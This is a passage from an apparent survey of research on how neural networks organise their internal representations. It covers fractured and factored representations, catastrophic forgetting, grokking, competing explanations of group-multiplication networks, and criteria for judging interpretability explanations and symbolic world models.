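A bigger concern is that the evolved networks had an advantage in the weight tests. Picbreeder made new pictures partly by altering weights, and visitors kept the ones they liked. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain that this favours networks in which altering weights produces variations that people find compelling. The weight tests, which change a weight to see whether the picture varies in a meaningful way, closely resemble that selection process. The comparison is therefore good evidence that accuracy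 doesn't guarantee good organisation, but weak evidence about how often gradient descent leads to bad organisation in other tasks.

Gradient descent may not have caused the disorder. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce existing pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the training method. The order of discovery could also matter, because the skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features could build on that symmetry.

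Kumar and colleagues also looked for fracture in language models. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three trials, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 every time. They took this as clear evidence that GPT-3 counted different objects with different mechanisms. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, so the example is now mainly of historical interest. The example was also weaker evidence than they suggested, because the mistake could have come from a step other than the addition, as many of Llama-3.1-8B's mistakes about months did.

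### Forgetting as a test of organisation

Researchers can't view most networks' neurons as pictures, so they need other tests. Lehman and Stanley use catastrophic forgetting, networks' tendency to lose what they have learned when they train on new data. They suggest that much of this forgetting comes from fractured entangled representations, in which a change made for some inputs disrupts the answers to others.

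Their simplest experiment uses the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetric V. They compared networks built by hand to represent the symmetry with networks trained from scratch:

1. Fine-tune the network on a different slope, using only values of *x* that are zero or above.
2. Fine-tune it back to the original slope on the same values.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Measure its error on negative values of *x*, which it never saw during fine-tuning.

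The hand-built networks forgot substantially less. In a similar experiment with images, Picbreeder networks forgot less than networks trained to draw the same pictures. Training new networks to copy the internal representations of well-organised ones also reduced forgetting, which is evidence that the representation itself causes the reduction.

A network with three weights, *a*, *b* and *k*, shows how this can work. Let *y* be *kax* when *x* is positive and *kb*|*x*| when it is negative, with all three weights starting at 1. If gradient descent raises the steepness on the right, *ka*, to 1.21, it changes *a* and *k* equally, so each becomes 1.1. The steepness on the left, *kb*, also rises to 1.1, although none of the training examples are there. When training restores the original steepness on the right, *a* and *k* return to 1, and so does the steepness on the left.

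This small network also shows that the two sides can lose their symmetry, since the left moved in the same direction as the right but not as far. Lehman and Stanley found that this could happen even in their hand-built networks if the new slope differed too much from the old one.

However, a network can pass this test without reusing anything. If the two sides had separate weights, training on the right would never affect the left, and the network would forget nothing. The test detects entanglement better than it detects fracture. Checking for reuse would require testing the network halfway through each cycle, when the slope on the left should follow the one on the right.

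It also isn't always clear what a network should reuse. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, |*x*| is also part of a repeating triangle wave. A network could represent it as a V whose slope can vary or as a wave whose frequency can vary. Both representations are unified and equally accurate on that interval, but they make different changes easy. Lehman and Stanley add that there may be no single best choice.

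### Rewarding regular activations

If good organisation makes activations more regular, one way to encourage it might be to reward regularity during training. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, do this with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They call it a unified factored organiser, or UFO. The main network trains to minimise

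task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the reward for compressible activations. The researchers rescale the activations first, so the main network can't lower the second term just by making them smaller.

The autoencoder trains at the same time, but only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might learn to reconstruct the irregular ones too, which would reduce the pressure on the main network to change them.

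The method has two versions. One compresses each neuron's activations across all inputs. For a 256 by 256 pixel picture, this reduces 65,536 activations to two numbers, although the autoencoder also receives the neuron's layer and type. The other compresses a whole layer's activations for one input at a time, which is more practical for large tasks.

Sheppard and colleagues first tried the method on the Picbreeder butterfly. In the successful runs, the neurons' images were more symmetric and showed more of the butterfly's main features than after ordinary training. This shows that gradient descent can produce much more orderly networks for these pictures. But the improvement depended on the random starting weights, and even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

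The results also show that a network can be regular without reusing structure. The network trained with the neuron-by-neuron version had many redundant neurons with nearly the same image. The method naturally leads to this, because a small family of similar images is easy to describe with two numbers each. A unified representation would need each feature only once, but the reconstruction error doesn't directly penalise extra copies. It also doesn't directly reward keeping the butterfly's body separate from its wings.

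Sheppard and colleagues cite two other attempts from 2026 to measure representational quality more quantitatively. An undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu applies total variation, a standard measure in image analysis, to neurons' activations. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so a row with values 0, 0, 1, 1 scores 1, while 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3. This can detect the fine, irregular detail in the trained skull network, but it can miss asymmetry and duplication, because a smooth image can be asymmetric and a layer can contain many copies of the same smooth image.

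In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) study when networks learn compositional solutions, which build an output from meaningful, reusable parts. Networks learned these solutions only within a narrow range of depths, which varied with the target, and only with particular sparse connections. Outside these conditions, gradient descent produced fractured solutions. It mattered which connections remained, so removing them at random wouldn't be enough. The researchers therefore developed a pruning method based on similarity to find suitable ones.

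### Faster grokking

Sheppard and colleagues also tested their method on a task with a measurable outcome, division modulo 97. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and counted it as having grokked once it got at least 99% of the other half right. The table gives the median number of training steps over eight runs, with and without weight decay.

| What the autoencoder compresses | Steps, with weight decay | Speed-up | Steps, without weight decay | Speed-up |
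|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 98,000 | – | 1,255,000 | – |
| Each attention weight, across problems | 8,000 | 12.3 | 11,000 | 114 |
| A layer's attention weights, one problem at a time | 13,000 | 7.5 | 16,000 | 78 |
| A layer's neurons, one problem at a time | 31,000 | 3.2 | 66,000 | 19 |
| Each neuron, across problems | 48,000 | 2.0 | – | – |

The much larger speed-ups without weight decay come from a slower baseline. The fastest method took slightly longer without weight decay than with it, but the ordinary transformer took almost 13 times as long. The fastest method was also less reliable without weight decay, since two of its eight runs did not grok within 4 million steps. The version that compresses each neuron across problems grokked in only one of eight runs, so it has no median. All these figures include only the transformer's training steps, not the compute used to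 train and run the autoencoder.

Controls suggest that the speed-up has more than one cause. Sheppard and colleagues also tried autoencoders with fixed random weights. When these compressed a layer's neurons or attention weights one problem at a time, the transformer grokked after 41,000 and 33,000 steps respectively. In both cases, the reduction in steps was at least three-quarters of that achieved with trained autoencoders. The researchers suggest that forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck may help by itself, because it encourages the network to treat all problems similarly.

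In the other version of the method, a random autoencoder barely sped up grokking when it compressed each neuron across problems, and it prevented grokking in seven of eight runs when it compressed each attention weight. The large speed-up from compressing attention weights therefore seems to depend on the autoencoder learning what regular activations look like.

These experiments are good evidence that pressure towards regular activations helps a network learn a general rule sooner, but they don't show that the resulting network is better organised than one that learns the rule later. Every baseline run also grokked, and images of a baseline transformer show highly regular patterns by the time it does. The researchers didn't compare the finished circuits or test whether one transformer contained fewer duplicates than another. Division modulo 97 is also a single operation, so a network has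 little opportunity to keep independent things apart.

### Five hidden processes

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) test separation much more directly in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained transformers on sequences from five processes that run at the same time, each with a hidden state. At every step, each process produces a symbol, and a single token stands for the combination of all five. There are 432 possible tokens, and nothing in the data marks them as having parts.

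To predict the next token, the transformer has to estimate the processes' hidden states from the tokens so far. It could keep one joint estimate covering every combination of states, or a separate estimate for each process. Shai and colleagues propose that transformers tend towards separate estimates, and call this the factored world hypothesis.

The difference is easiest to see with two processes that each have two states, 0 and 1. Suppose that after some tokens, the first process has an 80% chance of being in state 1 and the second has a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the joint probabilities are:

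| | Second in state 1 | Second in state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First in state 1 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| First in state 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The separate representation needs only the two numbers 0.8 and 0.3, which we can plot as a point in a square. The joint representation has four probabilities that add up to 1, so three can vary freely. We can plot the four probabilities as a point in a tetrahedron, where each corner represents certainty about one combination of states.

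If the processes are always independent, the joint probabilities contain no more information than the separate ones. All the possible points lie on a curved two-dimensional surface inside the tetrahedron, and each corresponds to one point in the square. But the surface bends through all three dimensions, so the activations of a network that stored the joint probabilities would vary in three directions, while a network that stored the separate probabilities would need only two. Researchers can therefore tell which kind a network stores by counting the directions in which its activations vary.

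The gap grows quickly with more processes. Each of the five processes in the experiment has a state made up of three probabilities, which can vary in only two dimensions because they must add up to 1. Tracking all five jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 5 × 2 = 10.

Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations. The number fell from about 100 before training to about 11 after. By this measure, the separate representation would need 10 dimensions and the joint one 135. The joint figure is lower than 242 because many of the joint representation's dimensions vary very little. Linear functions of the activations also accurately recovered the estimate for each of the five processes.

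The transformer in the main experiment had only 120 dimensions at each layer, so it couldn't have held the full joint representation. But transformers with 480 dimensions, more than enough to hold it, gave similar results.

Processes can overlap in the activations even when the total number of dimensions is low. To test for overlap, the researchers varied the symbols from one process while keeping the others fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations moved. If the directions for different processes are all at right angles, changing one estimate doesn't affect the others, and the dimensions for the five processes should add up to the number they occupy together. The separate counts added up to 14, while the processes together occupied 12 dimensions, so they were nearly but not perfectly separate. Before training, they had overlapped heavily.

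The separation begins in the transformer's learned representations of the 432 tokens, which use only about 12 directions. Identifying the five symbols separately takes 12, since three of the processes have three possible symbols (two directions each) and the other two have four (three directions each).

Part of the explanation may be how transformers produce probabilities. Each token's score is a weighted sum of activations, and these scores act like logarithms of probabilities. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. The final layer can therefore get the right score for a token by adding five separate contributions, without using the joint probabilities.

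The experiment also can't fully distinguish a model of the hidden states from a model of the next symbols. Shai and colleagues chose processes whose next-symbol probabilities determine the estimate of the hidden state, and vice versa. A transformer with five separate predictions of the next symbol would therefore contain the same information as one with five separate estimates of the hidden state.

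### When separation costs accuracy

Separate estimates lose information when the things they describe are correlated. Suppose two processes are always in the same state, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each process then has a 50% chance of being in state 1, just as it would if all four combinations were equally likely. Separate estimates for each process can't distinguish these two situations.

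Shai and colleagues created correlations by replacing some tokens with random ones. If a token is very unlikely given the transformer's estimate for the first process, it is more likely to be a random replacement, so it should also have less influence on the estimate for the second process. The best estimate for each process therefore depends on the others, and only a joint representation can fully capture this dependence.

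The transformers still started with separate representations. Their activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the proportion of random tokens. When 20% of tokens were random, the activations stayed close to 10 dimensions. With more noise, they later expanded into more dimensions, and the transformers made better predictions. Recurrent networks also tended towards separate representations, although the pattern was less clear in larger ones.

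Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards separation, because the transformers separated the parts early even though this made their predictions worse than they could have been. But the bias may be a more general one towards learning the simplest useful patterns first. The separate estimates are useful as soon as the transformer learns them, whereas the correlations only refine them, so a learner with this general bias would learn the estimates before the correlations without any special preference for separate parts.

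Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, proposes a measure of how much is lost by estimating hidden variables separately. It compares two observers, one who takes every interaction between the variables into account and another who estimates each variable on its own. Factorization regret is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their beliefs about the variable that determines the right action. If there are two options, and the first observer is 90% confident in one while the second gives each 50%, the regret is about 0.53 bits.

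In Schwarcz's everyday example, the same amount of light outside indicates a different time of day in summer than in winter. In his simulations, recurrent networks with fully trained connections learned to use such interactions and matched the full observer. Networks with random internal connections, where only the output was trained, did only as well as the separate observer and sometimes became more confident in a wrong answer as evidence accumulated. So a good world model should separate only what is independent given the evidence.

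### Why gradient descent looks disorganised in one study and organised in another

Kumar and colleagues criticise "representational optimism", the assumption that a network's internal representations improve along with its performance. Thomas (2025) goes further in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, arguing on theoretical grounds that training only to fit data systematically produces fractured entangled representations. Shai and colleagues, by contrast, describe their results as a reason for representational optimism. The Kumar and Shai experiments both used gradient descent, but they differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

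One difference between the two networks is their training data. The skull network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it never had to generalise to new inputs and could succeed without using the symmetry. The picture also contained no evidence that the mouth can move independently of the eyes. The transformer, in contrast, had plenty of evidence in its data that the five processes vary independently. There are also about 10²¹ possible sequences of eight tokens, too many for it to memorise.

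The architectures also differ. The skull network has no connections that skip layers, so each layer must rebuild everything that later layers will need. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total, and information can stay in its own directions from one layer to the next. This should make separation easier to maintain. Do and colleagues' results are further evidence that architecture strongly affects whether gradient descent finds an organised solution.

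The two studies test different aspects of organisation. The skull's symmetry tests reuse, because one mechanism could draw both sides. Shai and colleagues measured only separation. Three of their five processes are of the same kind, so a transformer might be able to use one mechanism to update all three estimates. They showed that the estimates occupy different directions, but not whether the transformer has one updating mechanism or three, so it could separate the estimates well and still be fractured.

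Their methods could also lead to different conclusions about the same network. Kumar and colleagues mostly examined single neurons and tested the effects of changing weights, while Shai and colleagues looked for directions in the activations without changing the weights. A transformer with neatly separated directions could still have neurons that look mixed, and changing one of its weights might disturb several estimates at once.

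The evidence from large language models is mixed too. Sheppard and colleagues cite several studies in which models arrange the days of the week, colours and counts in simple geometric patterns, which suggests good representations of those subjects. They also cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5's score for following instructions fell by 18.3% when researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models' representations may be more unified for subjects that are common in their training data and more fractured for rare ones.

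Kumar and colleagues propose an experiment that could test the effect of more data in the simple setting where they found the disorder. Researchers could train a network to draw two, four, eight or many more skulls instead of one, with an extra input specifying which skull to draw. If more examples lead to reuse, the symmetry should at some point start to appear in the early layers. Otherwise, the network will draw every skull accurately but still represent the left and right sides as unrelated.

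## Judging explanations of a network by their simplicity and unification

Researchers can display a Picbreeder network's neurons as pictures, but they know most networks' world models only through explanations they construct themselves. An explanation may be neat because it leaves out most of what a messy network does, or messy only because the researchers used a poor method. These flaws can be hard to detect. For example, two teams studied the same kind of small network, which had learned to combine shuffles, and explained it in incompatible ways.

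### Two explanations of the same networks

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a set of reversible operations that combine in this way a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to name the single shuffle equivalent to any two done in sequence. They concluded that the networks do this by multiplying matrices.

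A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices for shuffles *a* and *b* gives the matrix for the combined shuffle *ab*. On this account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate answer *c* a score that is highest when *c* = *ab*. The clock method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and discarding the rest did not hurt the network's performance.

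Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design but concluded that the neurons track individual cards. For example, one neuron might check whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some place *k*, and the second moves the card in some place *m* to place 5. The neuron has a different number for each place (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) and subtracts the number for *m* from the number for *k*. The result is zero only if *k* = *m*, which means that the card ends up in place 5. If the neuron fires, the network can rule out every combined shuffle that puts the card there. The answers to all 25 such questions together identify the combined shuffle. Stander and colleagues call this the coset method, after the mathematical name for sets of shuffles that agree on such a question.

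These neurons output zero when the sum is negative or zero, so each one misses some mismatches. Replacing the output with the sum's absolute value should therefore help. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, the average loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well.

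In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices in the main representation rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, just as the shuffles rearrange five cards. Each neuron's weights come from a pair of these points, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. Weights have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. Each team had therefore described part of the structure, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to give an answer.

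The new account also explained why, in the original results, networks learned one representation much more often than another whose matrices were the same size. The smallest suitable set has five points for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that use a network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the new explanation described a network exactly, the score of a candidate answer would depend only on how it differs from the right answer, so a network that got one pair of shuffles right would get all 14,400 pairs right. The program based on this explanation tests an idealised network on a single pair, then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.

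Across 100 networks, this program guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. The program based on the coset method guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues don't treat the 0% result as a refutation of the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

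The guarantees average 50.4%, but they are near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The new account did not fit 45 of the networks. Some of these had higher losses and larger weights than the networks it did fit, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. In those cases, the explanation seems to have failed because the network itself was messier.

Theory now supports part of the account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a similar network trained on every pair, each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation, in an especially simple form. Wu and colleagues' neurons also have this form, but the theorem does not imply that the neurons' weights come from a small set of points, the property that produces the coset pattern.

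### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite this dispute as a reason to have explicit standards for explanations of networks. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework combines criteria from four philosophical accounts of explanation, including Kuhn's. Let *E* be an explanation and *x* the observations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that it is meant to explain, such as a network's outputs. The main formulas are:

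- Accuracy: P(*x* | *E*), the probability of all the observations together.
- Co-explanation: log₂ [ P(*x* | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *E*)) ].
- Unification: the average co-explanation over the data to be expected if *E* is true.
- Parsimony: the number of entities that *E* posits.
- Conciseness: the number of bits needed to write *E* down, given background knowledge.
- Complexity: the length of the shortest program that generates *E*.
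- Resistance to variation: *E* is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase log₂ P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* is a chosen measure of complexity.

For parsimony, conciseness and complexity, lower numbers are better.

Suppose that under some explanation, two neurons each fire on half of all inputs and always fire together. The probability that both fire is 1/2, but it would be 1/4 if they were independent, so co-explanation is log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 1 bit. It is also 1 bit when neither fires, so unification is 1 bit. For two observations, co-explanation is the first term of Myrvold's measure, without the correction for what the observations already indicated about each other.

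Like Myrvold's measure, co-explanation gives no credit to a deterministic law whose parameters are all fixed. The law gives every output a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A lookup table that lists every output scores 0 for the same reason, so the measure can't distinguish the most fragmented explanation from the most unified one.

The law and the table score differently when their parameters are left open. Suppose one explanation is that a network adds two numbers and an unknown constant modulo 113, with all 113 constants equally likely. Any single answer has a probability of 1/113, but the constant, and therefore every other answer, can be worked out from one answer. For 50 answers, co-explanation is 49 × log₂ 113, or about 334 bits. A table with unknown entries still scores 0, because knowing one entry doesn't help predict the next. Stating the constant would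 make the law more accurate but reduce its co-explanation to 0, so a higher score isn't always better.

If the parameters are fixed, conciseness can distinguish a lookup table from a short program that computes the same sums. For addition modulo 113, the full table takes about 87,000 bits to write out, while the program takes 376. Complexity doesn't distinguish them, because the program also generates the table, so the table's complexity is at most about 376 bits too. Parsimony depends on whether one counts the table as one item or as 12,769 entries.

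Judging explanations by how hard they are to vary can also favour the table. Deleting an entry and guessing the answer saves 6.8 bits of description but loses 6.8 bits of accuracy, and changing an entry to a wrong answer is much worse. No small edit improves the table, so it counts as hard to vary even though a far shorter explanation exists.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a similar case, in which the explanation is a record of every calculation the network performs. They judge it accurate but neither simple nor unified, because it treats each input separately. Their judgment seems right, but it doesn't follow from the unification formula alone, which would also give zero to an elegant deterministic law. They add that the record predicts nothing new. They call success on new cases fruitfulness and consider it one of the three most important virtues, along with simplicity and resistance to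 variation.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) developed the method that Wu and colleagues used. Testing every input proves a network's exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Understanding how the network works should allow a shorter proof, so the method scores an explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because a program checks the guarantee against the network's weights.

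They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whichever number gets the most attention. This account supports several proofs:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
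| Test inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also assume the worst about small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the quantities that the explanation leaves open and the proof has to get from the network itself. The 95.3% proof works because a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on the inputs that mix those numbers. This proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than testing every input. The shortest proof in the table also relies on numbers well below the largest getting little attention, so it can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one.

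The guarantee depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for combining worst cases, it falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for the same explanation and networks. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee also tended to be better for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

The method has trouble with larger networks because its worst-case estimates of small errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues could accurately approximate the product of several matrices. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why these errors don't build up in practice.

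Another obstacle is that someone has to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activations of many layers using one shared list of features. In tests on a language model with 33 million weights, the guarantees were informative for individual layers but not for the whole model. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved over 90% of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13% of the last layer's.

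Much of the difficulty comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Initially, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Penalising this overlap while training the crosscoder raised the figure to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The language model itself did not change, so the original explanation had made its features look more entangled than they needed to be.

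### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations in one layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit it with some co-explanation because it uses the same dictionary for every input. But they doubt that its explanations are hard to vary. Some features barely affect the network's output, so a researcher could change them freely. Researchers can also keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear justification.

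Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit analysis highly for making testable claims about causes but poorly for unification. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time, and the standard criteria don't reward an explanation for using the same components in two related tasks. This is less true of some recent work, such as the 2026 studies of shared circuits for dates and for counting down. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs the most promising of the approaches they examine, because these proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity.

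Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing among sparse autoencoders by description length. Researchers usually prefer the one with the fewest active features, *L*₀. But identifying an active feature takes more bits when the dictionary is larger. If the dictionary has *D* features and each active feature's strength takes *B* bits, describing one token's activations takes at most about

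*L*₀ × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits. For one autoencoder trained on the language model GPT-2, *L*₀ is 65, *D* is 25,000 and *B* is 7, which gives 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376.

At the other extreme, the dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but the description would take about 2,006 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds.) The comparison somewhat favours the real autoencoder because it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the alternatives capture almost all of it.

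These figures also exclude the size of the dictionary. The real dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. Using it saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly, so the savings exceed its size after about 39,000 tokens. The savings from the dictionary of passages would never make up for its size.

Description length can also help decide when to split a feature. Suppose two features are each active half the time, independently of each other. Adding a third feature for "both" reduces the average number of active features from 1 to 0.75, so a preference for fewer active features favours it. But if we encode each feature separately, the description grows from 2 bits to 2.43. If the two were always active together, a single feature for "both" would need only 1 bit. Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained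 on handwritten digits, all with the same error. The dictionary that gave the shortest descriptions contained pen strokes that many digits share. Larger dictionaries contained nearly whole digits, and smaller ones had less meaningful fragments.

As with the description length of a probe, a short description of the activations doesn't show that a simple process produced them.

### Connecting an explanation to the network

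Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. "It keeps a grid of nine squares" would be a behaviourally faithful explanation of the tic-tac-toe lookup table, but not an explanatorily faithful one, because the table contains no grid.

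Interventions can test an explanation's intermediate steps, but several explanations may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations. They also tested two different algorithms by intervening on the activations, and both passed perfectly, each in more than one part of the network.

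The shuffling networks have the same problem. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and got similar results. Such interventions can rule out an explanation, but they give much weaker evidence that one is correct.

Requiring an explanation to predict new cases makes it harder to fit it to one network's quirks. Gross and colleagues developed their explanation on one transformer and then confirmed it on all 151. The level of detail also matters. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights use different representations, so an explanation that names particular representations may fail on the next network even if the general method carries over.

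The most direct way to check whether an explanation's simplicity belongs to the network is to measure the explanation's error. As with the two-part code, we can add the length of the explanation to the number of bits needed to correct its predictions of the network's activations and outputs. A simple explanation that ignores most of a complex network will need many bits of correction. If the total is small, the network's computation on those inputs has a short description. If it is large, the network may be complex, or the researchers may have chosen a poor description, as they did for modular multiplication before someone rearranged the numbers.

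## World models stated in words, equations or code

When a system writes out its world model, researchers do not need to extract it with probes or circuit analysis. They can count its symbols, list what it assumes to exist and see which cases it covers. For example, a program that describes two competing animal populations has to name every quantity it uses, so if no food supply appears in it, a reader can see that it treats food as irrelevant.

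People can also compare written theories exactly. Chemla, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Linguistics*, asked the language model Claude to check and correct proofs that certain theories of presupposition are equivalent. (A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted, as someone who says "she stopped smoking" takes for granted that she used to smoke.) A proof checker can confirm that a theory's consequences follow from its formal version, but a linguist still has to judge whether that version captures the original theory.

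Gaps in scope are also easier to find and repair. One of Spector's theories explained why "it" makes sense in "There isn't a bathroom or it is upstairs". The theory didn't explain why "it" also makes sense in "Either it is upstairs, or there isn't a bathroom", because it only let a phrase support a pronoun to its right. OpenAI's Codex helped revise the theory to cover both sentences, apparently without making it more complex.

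### Formula length against error

Symbolic regression has to balance a formula's length against its error, since a long enough formula can fit almost anything. For example, a formula could predict the orbital period *T*, in years, of each of the six planets known to Kepler from *r*, the planet's average distance from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. The formula's length is the number of constants, variables and operations in it, and its error is the mean squared error in *T*.

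| Formula for *T* | Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.51 | 1 | 112 | – |
| 2.84 × *r* | 3 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| *r* × √*r* | 4 | 0.000012 | 12.8 |
| 0.99984 × *r* × √*r* | 6 | 0.0000075 | 0.2 |
| *r* × (1.12 + 0.207 × *r*) | 7 | 0.088 | – |

The last formula can be discarded because shorter ones have smaller errors. Each of the others is the most accurate in the table for its length, so choosing among them requires a rule for trading accuracy against length. PySR, the program that Vafa and colleagues used on their planetary transformer, can score each formula by how much the natural logarithm of the error falls per extra symbol, compared with the next shorter formula. Kepler's third law, *r* × √*r*, has the highest score by a wide margin. Multiplying it by 0.99984 reduces the error by over a third, but probably only by fitting the rounding in the data.

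This score is a rule of thumb, not a description length. It uses the average error, so unlike the two-part code, it does not account for the amount of data and would be the same for six planets or six million.

The available operations also matter. Vafa and colleagues allowed formulas of up to 20 symbols, built from addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. These can express Newton's law of gravity, but without square roots they can't express Kepler's law as an exact formula for *T*. A search for *T* could find only an approximation, such as the last formula in the table. A search for *T*² could find the exact formula, *r* × *r* × *r*, which needs only five symbols.

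Language models can also use subject knowledge to propose formulas. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025), several models each proposed and revised equations for physical systems for up to 1,000 rounds. All the models were more accurate than PySR, and most had lower errors.

### How the language changes the ranking

Chemla and colleagues suggest measuring a linguistic theory's parsimony by the length of its code. They note that the result depends on whether the code is in Python or in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The choice of language can reverse the ranking of two short theories.

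Suppose a lamp has a button for each number from 1 to 30, and only the prime numbers turn it on. One theory lists the ten numbers that work, and the other states that they are the primes. In Python, the two theories could be:

`n in(2,3,5,7,11,13,17,19,23,29)`

`n>1 and all(n%d for d in range(2,n))`

The list takes 31 characters and the rule takes 36, so the list is simpler. In Lean with its standard mathematical library, the list also takes 31 characters, but the rule is `Nat.Prime n`, which takes 11. The rule is now much simpler because the count leaves out the library's definition of a prime.

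With 40 buttons, the list must also include 31 and 37, which brings it to 37 characters in Python. The rule is then shorter in both languages. More data can therefore make the same description shorter in both languages, but a theory may cover too few observations for this to happen.

Chemla and colleagues treat code length as a first approximation. They list generality as a separate criterion, so a principle covering several human languages is better than one covering a single language. They leave human scientists to make the final judgment of how much a theory explains.

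### World models as programs

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, test whether language models can write a world model when nobody tells them what it should contain. Each task simulates an unfamiliar system, such as a small ecosystem, which the researchers generate as a program and keep hidden. The language model does the following:

1. It reads which signals it can measure and which settings it can change.
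2. It buys experiments from a limited budget, for example by adding animals to one population or holding it constant.
3. It writes a program that states which quantities exist, which of them are hidden, and how they affect one another.
4. The benchmark's own software finds the best values for the program's coefficients, of which there can be at most 16.
5. The model revises the program or submits it.

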